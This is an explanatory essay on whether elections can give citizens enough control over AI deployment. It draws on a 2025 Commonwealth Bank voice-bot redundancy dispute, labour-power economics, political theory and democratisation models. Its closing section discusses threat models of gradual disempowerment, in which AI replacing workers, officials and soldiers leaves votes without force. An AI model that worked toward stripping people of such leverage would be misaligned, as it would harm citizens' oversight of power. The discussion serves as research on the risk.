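# Whether voting can give citizens enough power over how AI is used

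## The question and the standard for enough power

Democratic control of artificial intelligence is citizens' ability to decide, through elections, laws and other public institutions, what AI systems may do and who may use them. This became a practical question when companies and governments began using AI systems in offices, call centres and public services. Putting a system to use is usually called deployment, and whoever does it is the deployer. Research on democratic control draws on political science, labour economics and political philosophy about unchecked power.

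Most democracies are representative, meaning that citizens elect the people who govern them and can vote them out. Workers have also had power because they could stop working. This is a form of leverage, the harm a group can do by withholding something others need, such as work, taxes or military service. Transformative AI (AI able to do most paid work, or to change the economy in some other way as deeply as industrialisation did) would reduce workers' power, perhaps to very little. Citizens would still have their votes, but whether votes alone would give them enough say over how AI is used depends on what "enough" means. A small dispute at an Australian bank illustrates most of the difficulties.

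### Who decided at the Commonwealth Bank

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, switched on an AI "voice bot" for incoming customer calls. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the system worked out what each caller wanted and passed the call to a suitable specialist. In July the bank announced that 45 customer service jobs were redundant. Staff disputed this, and the Finance Sector Union reported in *WIN*, a notice to members, that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed its decision. A spokesperson told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the bank had made an error and the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised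 to the 45 workers and let them stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

Several parties contributed to this, starting with AI developers. Microsoft engineers had been building a new contact-centre system with the bank since early 2024, though Microsoft does not say that the 2025 voice bot resulted from that work. Developers decide what a system can do, but call-centre staff have no contract with them and nothing to withhold from them as leverage.

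The employer then made the decisions that mattered: whether and when to deploy the bot, and how many jobs to cut.

The regulator, the Fair Work Commission, deals mainly with consultation in a case like this. It does not license AI systems or approve redundancies in advance. Its *Model terms for enterprise agreements and copied State instruments* (2025) contain the consultation clause that applies when a workplace agreement has none of its own. The duty to consult begins once the employer "has made a definite decision" to introduce a major change. The employer must then give its reasons and the expected effects in writing, discuss ways to soften those effects, and consider what the staff say. It may withhold confidential or commercially sensitive information, and it does not need the staff's consent. *Workplace Restructuring, Change and Consultation*, a guide by the union Professionals Australia,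 also says that "the final decision rests with the employer". The Commonwealth Bank has its own agreement with its staff, which may require more than the model clause.

The legislature did not take up the matter until sixteen months after the bank announced the 45 redundancies. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) previewed two days of parliamentary hearings for the heads of the four largest banks. The committee's chair, Ed Husic, called the way big business uses AI "really serious" and wondered whether directors' insurance would cover boards that adopted AI without thinking it through. A committee can embarrass a bank and recommend a law, but it has no power to reinstate workers.

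Voters have their say last. Australians elected a parliament in May 2025, a month before the bot went live, and do not have to elect another until 2028. A voter who cared about bank call centres would have had to weigh them against tax, housing and every other issue in the same vote.

So the staff could influence only their employer, and they changed its decision because it had misjudged how much it needed them. Under Australian law a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, and rising call volumes showed that the bank still did. If the bot had handled the calls as planned, the union would have had little more than a right to be consulted, since Australian law protects strikes only during bargaining over a new agreement. The victory also did not prevent later cuts. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reported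 that by September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut at the bank that year. The bank replied that more than 500 of the people concerned had moved into other roles.

### The vote and the withholding of work

Two older sources of workers' power lie behind the dispute. Workers used the vote to obtain laws on hours, safety, dismissal and unemployment pay. They also withheld work, or credibly threatened to, and so obtained terms that no law required. This second source, bargaining power, is the leverage workers have over an employer because replacing them is costly.

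The cost of replacing workers also limits what they can win, because no employer will concede more to keep its staff than it would pay to do without them. In an ordinary strike, the employer loses sales and the workers lose wages, and the settlement depends largely on who can hold out longer. If software does the strikers' work, sales continue and the employer can hold out longer.

For much of the twentieth century each source protected the other. Elected parliaments made it lawful to organise and strike, and unions turned scattered employees into voters whom parties had to court. Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund, who write on labour law, describe the resulting bargain in Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025). Workers accepted some subordination on the job and less open conflict in return for economic security, a fairer distribution of income and power, and some civic respect. Democratic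 thinkers of the time were preoccupied with the causes of totalitarianism. Some had feared that without such a bargain dictatorial workplaces would breed undemocratic habits, others that frustrated workers would turn to socialism or communism. The bargain began to weaken in the 1970s, and today 6% of private-sector workers in the United States and 12% of workers in Britain belong to unions.

If each source protected the other, damage to one may weaken the other. Stephanie Bell and the economist Anton Korinek make this argument in *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024). They argue that AI lowers the value of human labour while the gains go to a few people. The resulting inequality gives elites more political influence and feeds corruption, populism and discontent. This weakens democracy, which becomes less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality grows again. A sudden displacement of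 workers could speed up this cycle. Bell and Korinek think policy can avert the danger, and their remedies include stronger unions and political reform.

### Pay and jobs in late 2026

American workers' share of national income is at a record low. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reported that it had dropped below half of gross domestic product, the country's total output, for the first time since 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a different level because its series covers businesses instead of the whole economy and adds an estimate for the self-employed. That series also fell, from 63.9% in early 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since it began in 1947, according to Rebecca Crosby's *A new low for American workers*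 (2026). Corporate profits rose 9% in that second quarter.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, do a lot of routine service work. The Commonwealth Bank's new system handles more than two million conversations a month. It identifies what a customer wants, answers simple questions, looks up the bank's published information and takes fraud disputes through a fixed process. It passes sensitive cases to a person, with a summary and suggested replies. Microsoft, which supplies the system, reports that about 84.6% of self-service messaging exchanges in May 2026 were resolved in the same channel. This figure covers only one kind of contact and does not measure how many jobs the system has replaced.

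Evidence on job losses is much less clear. The Finance Sector Union estimates that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs went in two years, but that total includes jobs lost to offshoring as well as to AI. Companies' explanations may also be unreliable. A firm may blame AI for cuts it wanted anyway, as the union accused the Commonwealth Bank of doing, or deny AI's role to avoid a dispute. When the owner of British Gas announced 1,300 job cuts, its chief executive said that AI "isn't driving these particular job reductions" and pointed to changing customer behaviour, according to ARY News' *British Gas owner Centrica to cut 1,300 jobs* (2026). The payments company Klarna and the computer firm IBM both rehired people after replacing staff with AI. Crosby notes that American unemployment is still relatively low, which suggests that mass displacement has not yet happened.

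The larger numbers come from scenarios about the future. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a critical article by Conor Lynch in In These Times (December 2026), describes three from the AI company Anthropic. In the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers has no job by 2030, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, falls from 60% to 45%. Lynch thinks a financial crash is more likely, but also points out that Anthropic's documents for investors put its potential market at $40 trillion a year, a figure the company based largely on what the world's knowledge workers earn. The scenario doesn't prove anything about 2030, but it does show what investors are paying for.

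Many economists think AI did not cause workers' weakness up to now. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (2020) that American workers lost the ability to claim a share of their firms' profits because unions shrank and shareholders pressed managers harder to hold down pay. One sign is that large firms, unionised firms and highly profitable industries now pay a smaller premium over similar jobs elsewhere. If workers could not push for raises even when jobs were plentiful, that would also explain why unemployment fell very low before the pandemic without setting off inflation, which technology alone does not explain. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, went further in 2021 and blamed policymakers for tolerating high unemployment, letting the minimum wage lose value and failing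 to protect workers who tried to organise.

The timing favours them, because the official labour share began its long decline more than two decades before AI agents were used in any call centre. Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, lists automation, globalisation and weaker unions together. These are hard to separate, since a union is easier to defeat when employers can move the work abroad or automate it. Bogg and Estlund likewise trace part of the unions' decline to the shift from factories to offices and to the splitting of firms into chains of contractors.

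Whether voting can give citizens enough power depends largely on why workers are weak. If bad policy made them weak, better policy can make them stronger, and elections are the way to get it. If their work is becoming less scarce, a new law can restore the right to strike but not how much a strike costs the employer. The record up to 2026 fits the policy explanation better, but we cannot tell from it how far that explanation will continue to hold once software can do most of the strikers' work.

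### Influence, control and freedom from a master

People who say that citizens should "have a say" may mean several things. The weakest is influence, which citizens have if the outcome would have been different had they wanted something else. Control also requires the outcome to move in the direction they want. If call-centre staff protest against a bot and the bank responds by sending their work abroad, they have influenced the outcome but not controlled it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit makes a similar distinction in *On the People's Terms* (2012), a book on what makes a government's power legitimate.

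Pettit is better known for a third idea, non-domination, which defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's unchecked power, even if that power is not used. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he can do as he likes only while his master allows it, so he has to keep his master happy. Pettit's everyday test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. By that test, a bank that could cut the 45 jobs tomorrow but keeps them out of generosity still dominates its staff. To be free, the staff would need a check on the bank that does not depend on its goodwill.

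A critic can object that all cooperation exposes people to someone's discretion, and that removing all such exposure would require endless committees. Pettit replies that discretion is harmless when the people subject to it can contest it effectively. The standard requires power to be accountable, which still leaves managers plenty of discretion.

Elizabeth Anderson applied a related argument to employers in *Private Government* (2017). For Anderson, government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. It is public when the people who take the orders are entitled to know about decisions and take part in them, and private when the rulers can tell them it is none of their business. Anderson argues that most American workplaces are private governments. Employers can generally dismiss workers at will, and their rules may cover speech, dress and conduct outside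 working hours. Economists have often replied that a worker can quit as freely as a boss can fire. Anderson answers that a dictatorship is still a dictatorship even if people are free to emigrate.

The economist Tyler Cowen, responding in the same book, thought this was exaggerated. Cowen argued that firms compete for workers, so a harsh employer has to pay more or lose people, and that many workplace rules exist because colleagues and customers want them. This is a fair description of jobs for which employers compete, but it fits poorly where workers would lose a lot by leaving. If AI removes the vacancies in an occupation, everyone in it would lose more by leaving.

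Anderson's argument also applies to uses of AI that don't eliminate jobs. In October 2026, the news site bdnews24 reported in *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* that workers at the British firm found the practice "oppressive and dystopian". Those workers can vote in every election and still have no say in how AI scores them. Power over public decisions is therefore separate from power over one's own working life, and a citizen may have a good deal of one and hardly any of the other. A law can connect them, for example by giving an elected works council rights over monitoring.

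### Why one vote is the wrong unit

It is tempting to measure a citizen's power by the chance that his or her vote decides an election. Suppose that n other people vote between two candidates, that n is even, and that each is equally likely to go either way. One more vote is decisive only if the others split exactly in half. The number of ways this can happen is n! / ((n/2)!)², out of 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of voting. Stirling's approximation, n! ≈ √(2πn)(n/e)ⁿ, reduces the ratio to

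√(2/(πn)).

With a million other voters, the chance is 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250. This result depends entirely on each voter being equally likely to back either candidate. If each voter instead backs one candidate with probability p, the formula is multiplied by (4p(1−p)) raised to the power n/2. With p at 51% and a thousand voters, the chance falls only from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 48. With a million voters, it falls to around 1 in 10⁹⁰, which is effectively zero.

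Neither model is realistic, since nobody knows beforehand exactly how an electorate leans. If the uncertainty is spread over a range of values of p, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly f/n, where f is the probability density at an even split. If every value between 45% and 55% is equally likely, f is 10, and the chance for a million voters is 1 in 100,000. Someone who cares about millions of fellow citizens may find that worth a trip to the polling station. But no single person can rely on that chance to affect the result, and if it were the measure of democratic power, every large democracy would fail, leaving nothing to compare.

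The results are very different for groups. When a million people vote by the toss of a coin, the winning margin is typically around 1,000 votes, the square root of the number of voters. The Commonwealth Bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff, voting as a bloc, would decide such an election about 98% of the time. In the electorate that leans 51 to 49, the expected margin is 20,000, so the same bloc could not change the result. A bloc of 22,000, a little over 2% of all voters, would make the trailing candidate win about 98% of the time.

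In real voting blocs, some members don't vote with the rest, and members have to know what they want and care about it more than about other issues. Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee a policy. But a group, unlike a lone voter, can have a measurable effect. Political scientists can study this effect as responsiveness, meaning how much policy changes when a group's opinion changes. The groups that matter for AI include people who work with a system or lose work to it, people it is used on, and the general public. Their interests can conflict. For example, a customer may like a bot that a clerk is worried about.

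### The four tests

There is no established standard for how much power over technology is enough. The four tests below are a working standard, based on the distinctions above and the ways power failed or ran out in the bank case.

| Test | What counts as passing | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Influence: the outcome would have been different had citizens wanted something else | Decisions change when a group's wishes change, including when richer or better organised interests want the opposite | Decisions take the same course whatever the group wants, or match its wishes only when powerful interests share them |
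| Refusal: the people affected can stop or delay a use of AI | They, or a body answerable to them, can halt or postpone the use until someone independent has heard their objections, and they risk no punishment for trying | They may comment, complain afterwards or resign |
| Reach: a public decision binds those who deploy AI before the use is hard to undo | Rules cover the actual deployers, and inspection and penalties begin while reversal is still affordable | Rules arrive after staff have dispersed and systems have become indispensable, or bind only those who volunteer |
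| Durability: the power would last if rulers and owners no longer needed citizens' work, taxes or soldiers | The power rests on something that people in office or in charge of firms cannot take away once they stop needing the public | The power rests on an employer's need for labour, a treasury's need for wage taxes, or goodwill |

The influence test is whether the government would have decided differently had the majority felt otherwise, so some citizens can fail to get their way even when the test is passed. If most citizens want faster answers from their bank and accept that it will employ fewer clerks, a government that permits the bot is responding to them, and the clerks have lost fairly. The test is hard to apply to a single decision, and the best evidence comes from many decisions on which groups disagreed.

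Refusal is the test most open to abuse. If every affected group had a permanent veto, 45 people could block a service that millions prefer, and the first group to object would decide for everyone else. The test therefore requires only the power to stop or delay a use until someone other than the deployer has weighed the objection. A right to leave does not meet the test, for the reason Anderson gives.

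Reach usually depends on timing. A bank can switch off a bot in an afternoon during its first month. Two years later, the experienced staff and the old telephone system are gone, so a law with the same wording would cost far more to obey. Reach therefore depends on how quickly legislatures and inspectors act compared with how quickly AI is deployed, as well as on what the law says.

Nobody can observe durability directly, because no country has yet stopped needing its people's work. The evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that live on oil revenue, and from theories about why governments obey election results. The strike would have failed this test even when unions were strongest, so some will object that the test is unfairly strict. That failure hardly mattered for most of the twentieth century, because employers had no prospect of doing without labour. The test matters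 now because AI companies are raising money on the prospect that employers will be able to do so.

For uses of AI that affect people's livelihoods or liberty, enough power means passing all four tests, influence, refusal, reach and durability, to a reasonable degree. A strong result on one does not make up for failing another. For example, a public that changes its government's mind gains little if the resulting rule binds nobody in time. The Commonwealth Bank staff had influence over their employer and a rough form of refusal, since the tribunal dispute ended with the bank withdrawing the cuts. They lacked reach, because no public decision bound the bank before it acted. They also lacked durability, because the 45 jobs were saved by a stream of phone calls that the bot could not yet handle.

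## Finding what makes those in power accept a vote

A government that loses an election still commands the army and the police, and rich people who dislike the winner still own their companies. In established democracies, they nearly always accept the result anyway. Durability, the last of the four tests, depends on why they accept it. If they do so because they need voters' work, taxes or military service, voting may lose power as that need declines, but it may keep its power if they have other reasons.

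During the nineteenth century, most Western elites gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to use it to tax them. In the best-known explanation, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites did this to prevent revolution, and that promising benefits instead would not have worked.

### Why a promise was not enough

Acemoglu's *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024), a set of lectures, contains a simple version of the model. A small elite receives a share θ of all income, and the poor majority divides the remaining 1−θ. If the poor revolt, they always win, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, leaving them 1−μ to divide. They therefore gain from revolt when 1−μ is greater than 1−θ, that is, when θ is greater than μ.

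An elite facing this threat would rather hand out money than power, because it can stop paying later. In the model, the poor can organise a revolt only in some years, perhaps during a recession or after a lost war. In those years the elite taxes itself to placate them. Once the danger has passed, it has no reason to continue, so the poor don't believe a promise that it will. Economists call this a commitment problem.

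The model also shows how much such a promise is worth. Let q be the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and let β be the weight people give to next year's income compared with this year's. Suppose the elite pays as much as the poor could wish, but only in dangerous years. Compared with setting taxes themselves every year, the poor then gain only a fraction

1 − β(1−q).

With β at 0.95 and danger in one year out of ten, the fraction is 0.145, so the promise is worth about a seventh as much as the vote. The vote is more credible because it also lets the majority set taxes in years without danger. An elite that would lose everything in a revolution prefers to grant the vote.

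If danger comes in nine years out of ten, the fraction rises to 0.905 and the promise is nearly as good as the vote. The model therefore implies, oddly, that a permanently well-organised working class may get benefits instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe. Its elite built a welfare state but kept control of government. All men over 25 could vote after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled voting in the countryside.

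Those in power can also resort to repression. When Acemoglu adds this option to the model, democracy emerges only at middling levels of inequality, because the poor have too little to gain from revolt in a fairly equal society, while the rich in a very unequal one would lose so much to democratic taxes that they prefer to pay for repression. The predictions are also less clear-cut than they first appeared. Acemoglu and Robinson corrected their paper in 2018, and the lectures include a middle range of cases in which the elite only sometimes concedes the vote and a revolution may break out.

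British history fits the basic story quite well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 Reform Act, opposed universal suffrage and told parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The act followed two decades of riots. It enlarged the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. In the 1850s, when there was less unrest, Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons saw no need. In 1867, after a sharp recession and riots in Hyde Park, parliament raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

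But a threat is hard to measure, and not every reform followed one. Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015) quotes an objection by Roger Congleton, an economist who studied reforms between 1830 and 1930. He argues that governments nearly always made these changes through existing constitutional rules, that no country had a large revolt before every reform, and that some large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. Acemoglu and Robinson can reply that a timely reform prevents the revolt that would have proved the danger. That may be true, but it makes their theory hard to refute. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tried to avoid this problem by studying events in neighbouring countries, which might frighten an elite without any unrest at home. Acemoglu himself concludes that some evidence supports the theory and much remains to be done.

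### When revolt can fail

The assumption that revolts always succeed leaves out what matters most for durability. The calculation below therefore adds a chance p of success. This is a simplification added here, not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's model. If rebels who fail end up with nothing, revolt pays on average when

p(1−μ) > 1−θ.

Suppose a revolt would destroy 30% of the economy (μ = 0.3). If the elite has half of all income (θ = 0.5) and a revolt is certain to succeed (p = 1), the poor can expect 70% of the original income if they revolt and 50% if they don't, so the elite must concede something. If the elite has 90% of income (θ = 0.9) but a revolt has only a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05), the poor can expect 3.5% by revolting, which is less than the 10% they already have. The elite then doesn't have to concede anything, even though a successful revolt would multiply the poor's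 income by seven.

Greater inequality alone makes revolt more worthwhile. When the elite has half of all income, revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is better than five in seven. When the elite has 90%, that threshold falls to one in seven. So a growing concentration of income would free an elite from public pressure only if the elite also became much harder to overthrow.

The formula oversimplifies the consequences of failure. Failed rebels may lose their lives as well as their income, which makes revolt less attractive than the formula implies. On the other hand, Dahl, Gjerløw and Rudolfsen note in *The Pillars of Protest*, a review by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that campaigns that missed their main target have sometimes helped to bring about democracy later. They also cite an estimate that non-violent campaigns that won over large parts of the security forces were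 46 times more likely to succeed than those that didn't. That number partly reflects soldiers joining the side that was already winning, but it still suggests that rulers depend heavily on people who are willing to follow orders.

### Which protesters brought democracy

If elites give way to people who can hurt them, it should matter who is protesting. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, tested this with new data on anti-government movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. They recorded which group dominated each movement, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes or peasants. They then examined whether democracy followed, comparing the movements with one another and with cases without organised mass opposition.

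Industrial workers' movements did best, and their link with democracy held up when the researchers allowed for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The link between urban movements and democracy was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the researchers' summary for general readers, reports that peasant movements rarely led to democracy. Workers may rise up mainly when a regime is already failing, which would make them look more effective than they are. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, included tests for this kind of problem, and the result for industrial workers held up particularly well.

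Two things could explain this success. Workers could stop production, which peasants scattered across villages could hardly do. They also had unions, labour parties and contacts abroad, which made it easier to act together. If their success came from being able to stop production, automation would remove that advantage, but if it came from organisation, other organised groups might take the workers' place. The study doesn't separate the two explanations, though it puts more stress on organisation.

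Dahlum (2023) found in *Joining forces* that socially diverse movements were more likely to overthrow regimes and to produce more democratic institutions, and that this was not simply because they were bigger. In El Salvador, a movement made up largely of peasants failed in 1932. In 1944, workers, public employees, peasants and the urban middle classes joined in the "Strike of Fallen Arms" and brought down the government. A broad movement can cause disruption in more places, and its members are more likely to have relatives and friends among the government's soldiers and officials.

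*Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, limits how much anyone can conclude from this evidence. It examined campaigns for democracy with at least 1,000 participants from 1900 to 2019, allowing their effect to change over time. Mass protest made a transition to democracy more likely only between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s. The study detected no effect before or after that period. The finding doesn't depend on a few famous cases, since more than 20 successes would have to become failures before the peak noticeably flattened. The paper also cites political scientist Erica Chenoweth's count, in which the success rate of non-violent movements fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010.

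The study starts too late to test Acemoglu and Robinson's main cases, and it measures protest, not elites' fear of it. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) argue that after the Russian Revolution of 1917, fear alone led elites in other countries to give urban workers shorter hours and larger social programmes. Even so, economies needed workers as much in 1950 as in 1990, but mass protest regularly led to democracy only in the later period, so being needed was evidently not enough. The recent decline also began before AI could do much of anyone's job, so the public's chance of success can fall for reasons other than AI replacing workers.

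### Mass armies and the vote

Rulers have needed people as soldiers as well as workers. The sociologist Max Weber thought that democratisation originated in the rise of disciplined infantry. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), Stanislav Andreski similarly argued that societies tend to be less unequal when more of the population serves in war. Swedish campaigners for the vote used the slogan "one man, one vote, one gun". In Britain, the 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19, but barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

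States did not always grant the vote in return for military service, because they could force men to serve without offering them anything. Prussia had conscription and a voting system that gave the rich far more weight, and Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 without any national vote. Military defeat sometimes did more for democracy than service. Acemoglu and Robinson connect the French republic of 1870 and the German one of 1919 with the unrest that followed the collapse of each country's armies. An elite that has lost its army cannot easily put down a revolt, so the revolt is much more likely to succeed.

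Technology has already reduced the need for soldiers once. In a 2014 study of great powers since 1600, Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argued that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precise long-range weapons later made them less useful. If voting rights depended on military service alone, they should have weakened as those armies shrank. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely on the argument that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote. It stopped drafting people in 1973, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. That is encouraging, though the government still needed young people as workers and taxpayers.

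### Why losers leave office

Elites have sometimes taken the vote back, which Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model assumes they cannot do. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850, and had a coup the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for such reversals in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), where democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a reason to overthrow it, and very unequal societies may alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

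In another model from Acemoglu's lectures, the rich can keep elections but spend more on lobbying and other forms of influence. In its simplest version, the extra spending exactly cancels the advantage citizens gained from democracy, so economic policy is as likely to favour the rich as it was before democracy.

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski argues that losing parties accept defeat when they would rather wait for another chance to win than fight now. They need a real chance of winning later and a defeat they can live with until then. This may help explain why rich democracies last, since their losers have a comfortable life to protect. Dahl and colleagues quote a 1997 estimate by Przeworski and Fernando Limongi that the risk of breakdown was "practically zero" above an income of $4,000 per person in 1990 dollars, but they add that recent scholars doubt whether this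 still holds.

In Przeworski's account, the losing side accepts a vote because it expects a chance to win a later one, and this reason does not directly depend on anyone's labour. If labour lost its value, the account would predict that democracy survives as long as owners and workers both expect to win sometimes and neither can ruin the other. Democracy would be in danger if control of the government became so valuable that no party would accept losing it.

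Przeworski gave a harsher account of voting in a 1999 essay. When people are about equally strong, the larger side would probably win a fight, so an election shows both sides the likely result without bloodshed. He noted that this stops working when warfare becomes professional and technical, because the vote count no longer shows who would win. On that view, a large majority would have little power to enforce its votes if its members had no economic or military role.

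Other theorists concentrate on how citizens act together. In a 1997 article, Barry Weingast described a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups. The ruler can safely abuse one group if the other stands by. If both resist, the ruler falls, but each will resist only if it expects the other to join in. A constitution helps by setting clear limits, so that everyone can see when to resist. James Fearon argued in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011) that elections themselves provide such a signal, because everyone can see that a government has cancelled a vote, even if they disagree about whether it is doing badly.

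South Korea showed how this can work in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of parliament asked. Crowds gathered outside parliament, members climbed fences to get in, and within hours they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. A large union federation called a general strike. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

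Weingast's and Fearon's theories explain how citizens can make the most of their power, but their resistance must still be able to harm the ruler. Citizens who know when to protest are less of a threat if the economy runs without them and the guards are machines. The theories predict that constitutions and regular elections would still help if labour lost its value, but only while rulers needed people who might refuse to obey.

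### Ideas, parties, courts and habit

Elites may also accept votes because they think it right, or for other political reasons. Acemoglu doubts that enlightenment explains much, since democracy usually arrived amid conflict and the spread of ideas doesn't explain why it came to one country before another. Acemoglu and Robinson do accept that changing values contributed, especially to women getting the vote. In *Intellectuals and Democratization*, Kurzman and Leahey propose that intellectuals also helped bring about democracy, alongside the workers and middle classes who usually get the credit. If elites accept votes out of conviction, voting could survive workers losing their leverage for as long as soldiers, judges and officials still believed in it. But if machines took over part of their work, voting would depend on the convictions of fewer people.

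Competition within the elite is a more practical explanation. A party may extend the vote because it hopes the new voters will support it. Daniel Ziblatt argues in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017) that democracy was safer where the parties of the wealthy were strong enough to win elections, as in Britain, than where they were weak, as in Germany. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, whom Acemoglu discusses, suggest that a wider electorate could benefit elites by reducing costly favours to small groups of supporters. None of these motives depends on voters being valuable as workers, but the one Oded Galor and Omer Moav propose does. In their account, elites gained from a wider franchise because it went with investment in people's skills. That motive would disappear if skilled labour stopped being profitable.

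Courts can protect a losing party from the winner, so politicians who expect to lose one day have reason to create strong courts. But judges have no troops and depend on other people to carry out their rulings. After labour lost its value, courts would probably slow an attack on the vote, but they could hardly stop one that the security forces supported.

Habit may matter more than it sounds. Dankwart Rustow argued in 1970 that politicians may first accept democracy as a compromise and come to believe in it through practice. The American voting age is a small example of a rule that has outlasted part of its original purpose. Habit would give a democracy time, perhaps decades, after its people lost their economic leverage. It also tends to hide the problem, since elections would look the same as long as nobody with enough power tried to ignore one.

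Democracies that arose in poor farming societies are the strongest challenge to a theory based on labour. Norway, Switzerland and much of the United States had wide male suffrage when most people worked on the land. Many of those farmers owned their fields and had military training or guns, so they had some power. Landless labourers had less. Albertus, in *Landowners and democracy*, describes the common view that large landowners oppose democracy partly because a secret ballot makes it harder to control how their workers vote.

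India held its first general election in 1951–52 with universal adult suffrage, when fewer than one in five people could read. Labour was plentiful, and most workers had very little bargaining power. Indira Gandhi suspended much of the democratic system in 1975, but in 1977 she held an election, lost it and left office. Ideas, the organisation built up during the independence movement and competition between parties explain this better than the price of labour does. Still, the country could not replace its farm labourers as a group, because they grew its food, even though a landlord could replace any one of them.

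## Testing whether automation would leave votes without force

If AI did most paid work, governments and employers could do without the labour of a whole population. People would then lose even the protection that India's farm labourers had as a group. Several writers on AI conclude that votes would lose much of their force, even if elections continued.

They argue, roughly, that governments and owners share power with ordinary people partly because they need them. In their scenario, AI becomes able to do most of what people now do for governments and owners, including the work of officials, police officers and soldiers. Governments and companies adopt it widely because those that hold back fall behind their rivals. Refusing to work or obey then does little damage, so those in power stop giving way to the public, and elections either end or decide very little.

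Historical evidence only partly supports the claim that being needed gives people power. Researchers can only forecast whether AI will be able to do most work and how far governments will adopt it. The effect this would have on votes is even more speculative, because every state so far has depended on its people. The closest evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue.

### How elections could continue but matter less

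In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that people keep institutions working for them both deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and as a side effect of being needed. A state that needs educated workers, for example, has a reason to build schools whoever wins the election. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this side effect may do more than voting to keep institutions working for people, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

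The side effect could disappear without anyone planning a takeover. A government might replace officials with AI to keep up with rival states, to save money, or to get staff who don't take bribes or build their own power. Ministers might then ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Elections would continue, but the winners would decide less. Kulveit and colleagues go on to argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence and even die out, but the argument about elections does not depend on that much larger claim.

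Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. AI that replaced human labour would, they argue, remove most of the financial reason and weaken the threat. Some critics reply that people will always want humans for certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want human teachers, but a state with no use for educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. This answer assumes that parents' votes would not give the state enough reason to pay, which is the point in dispute.

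von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, adds a danger from competition between countries. Democracies may have lasted partly because they grew faster, won more wars and used information better than dictatorships did. Soviet planners, for instance, could not process enough information to run an economy well from the centre. AI might do this for a dictator, and machines might replace the motivated soldiers and inventive firms that gave democracies an advantage. It is not certain how large that advantage was. One study that von Knebel cites found that national income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic, but researchers disagree about whether democracies innovate more.

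### Strikes and wage taxes

The claim that strikes would lose force is the best supported part of the argument, though it is less clear how many workers this will affect. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) considered two possibilities. Under "quasi-automation", AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers, who keep their leverage and grow richer. Under full automation, the owners of capital receive all the income from production and nobody has any work to withhold. Boix thought quasi-automation more likely, citing a 2017 estimate that creative and specialist jobs would be hard to automate. AI systems have since become good at programming and mathematics, so skilled workers look less safe from automation than they did then.

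Workers can also use their leverage before they lose it. American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 failed to win a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries, but they did obtain protection against fully automated equipment, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

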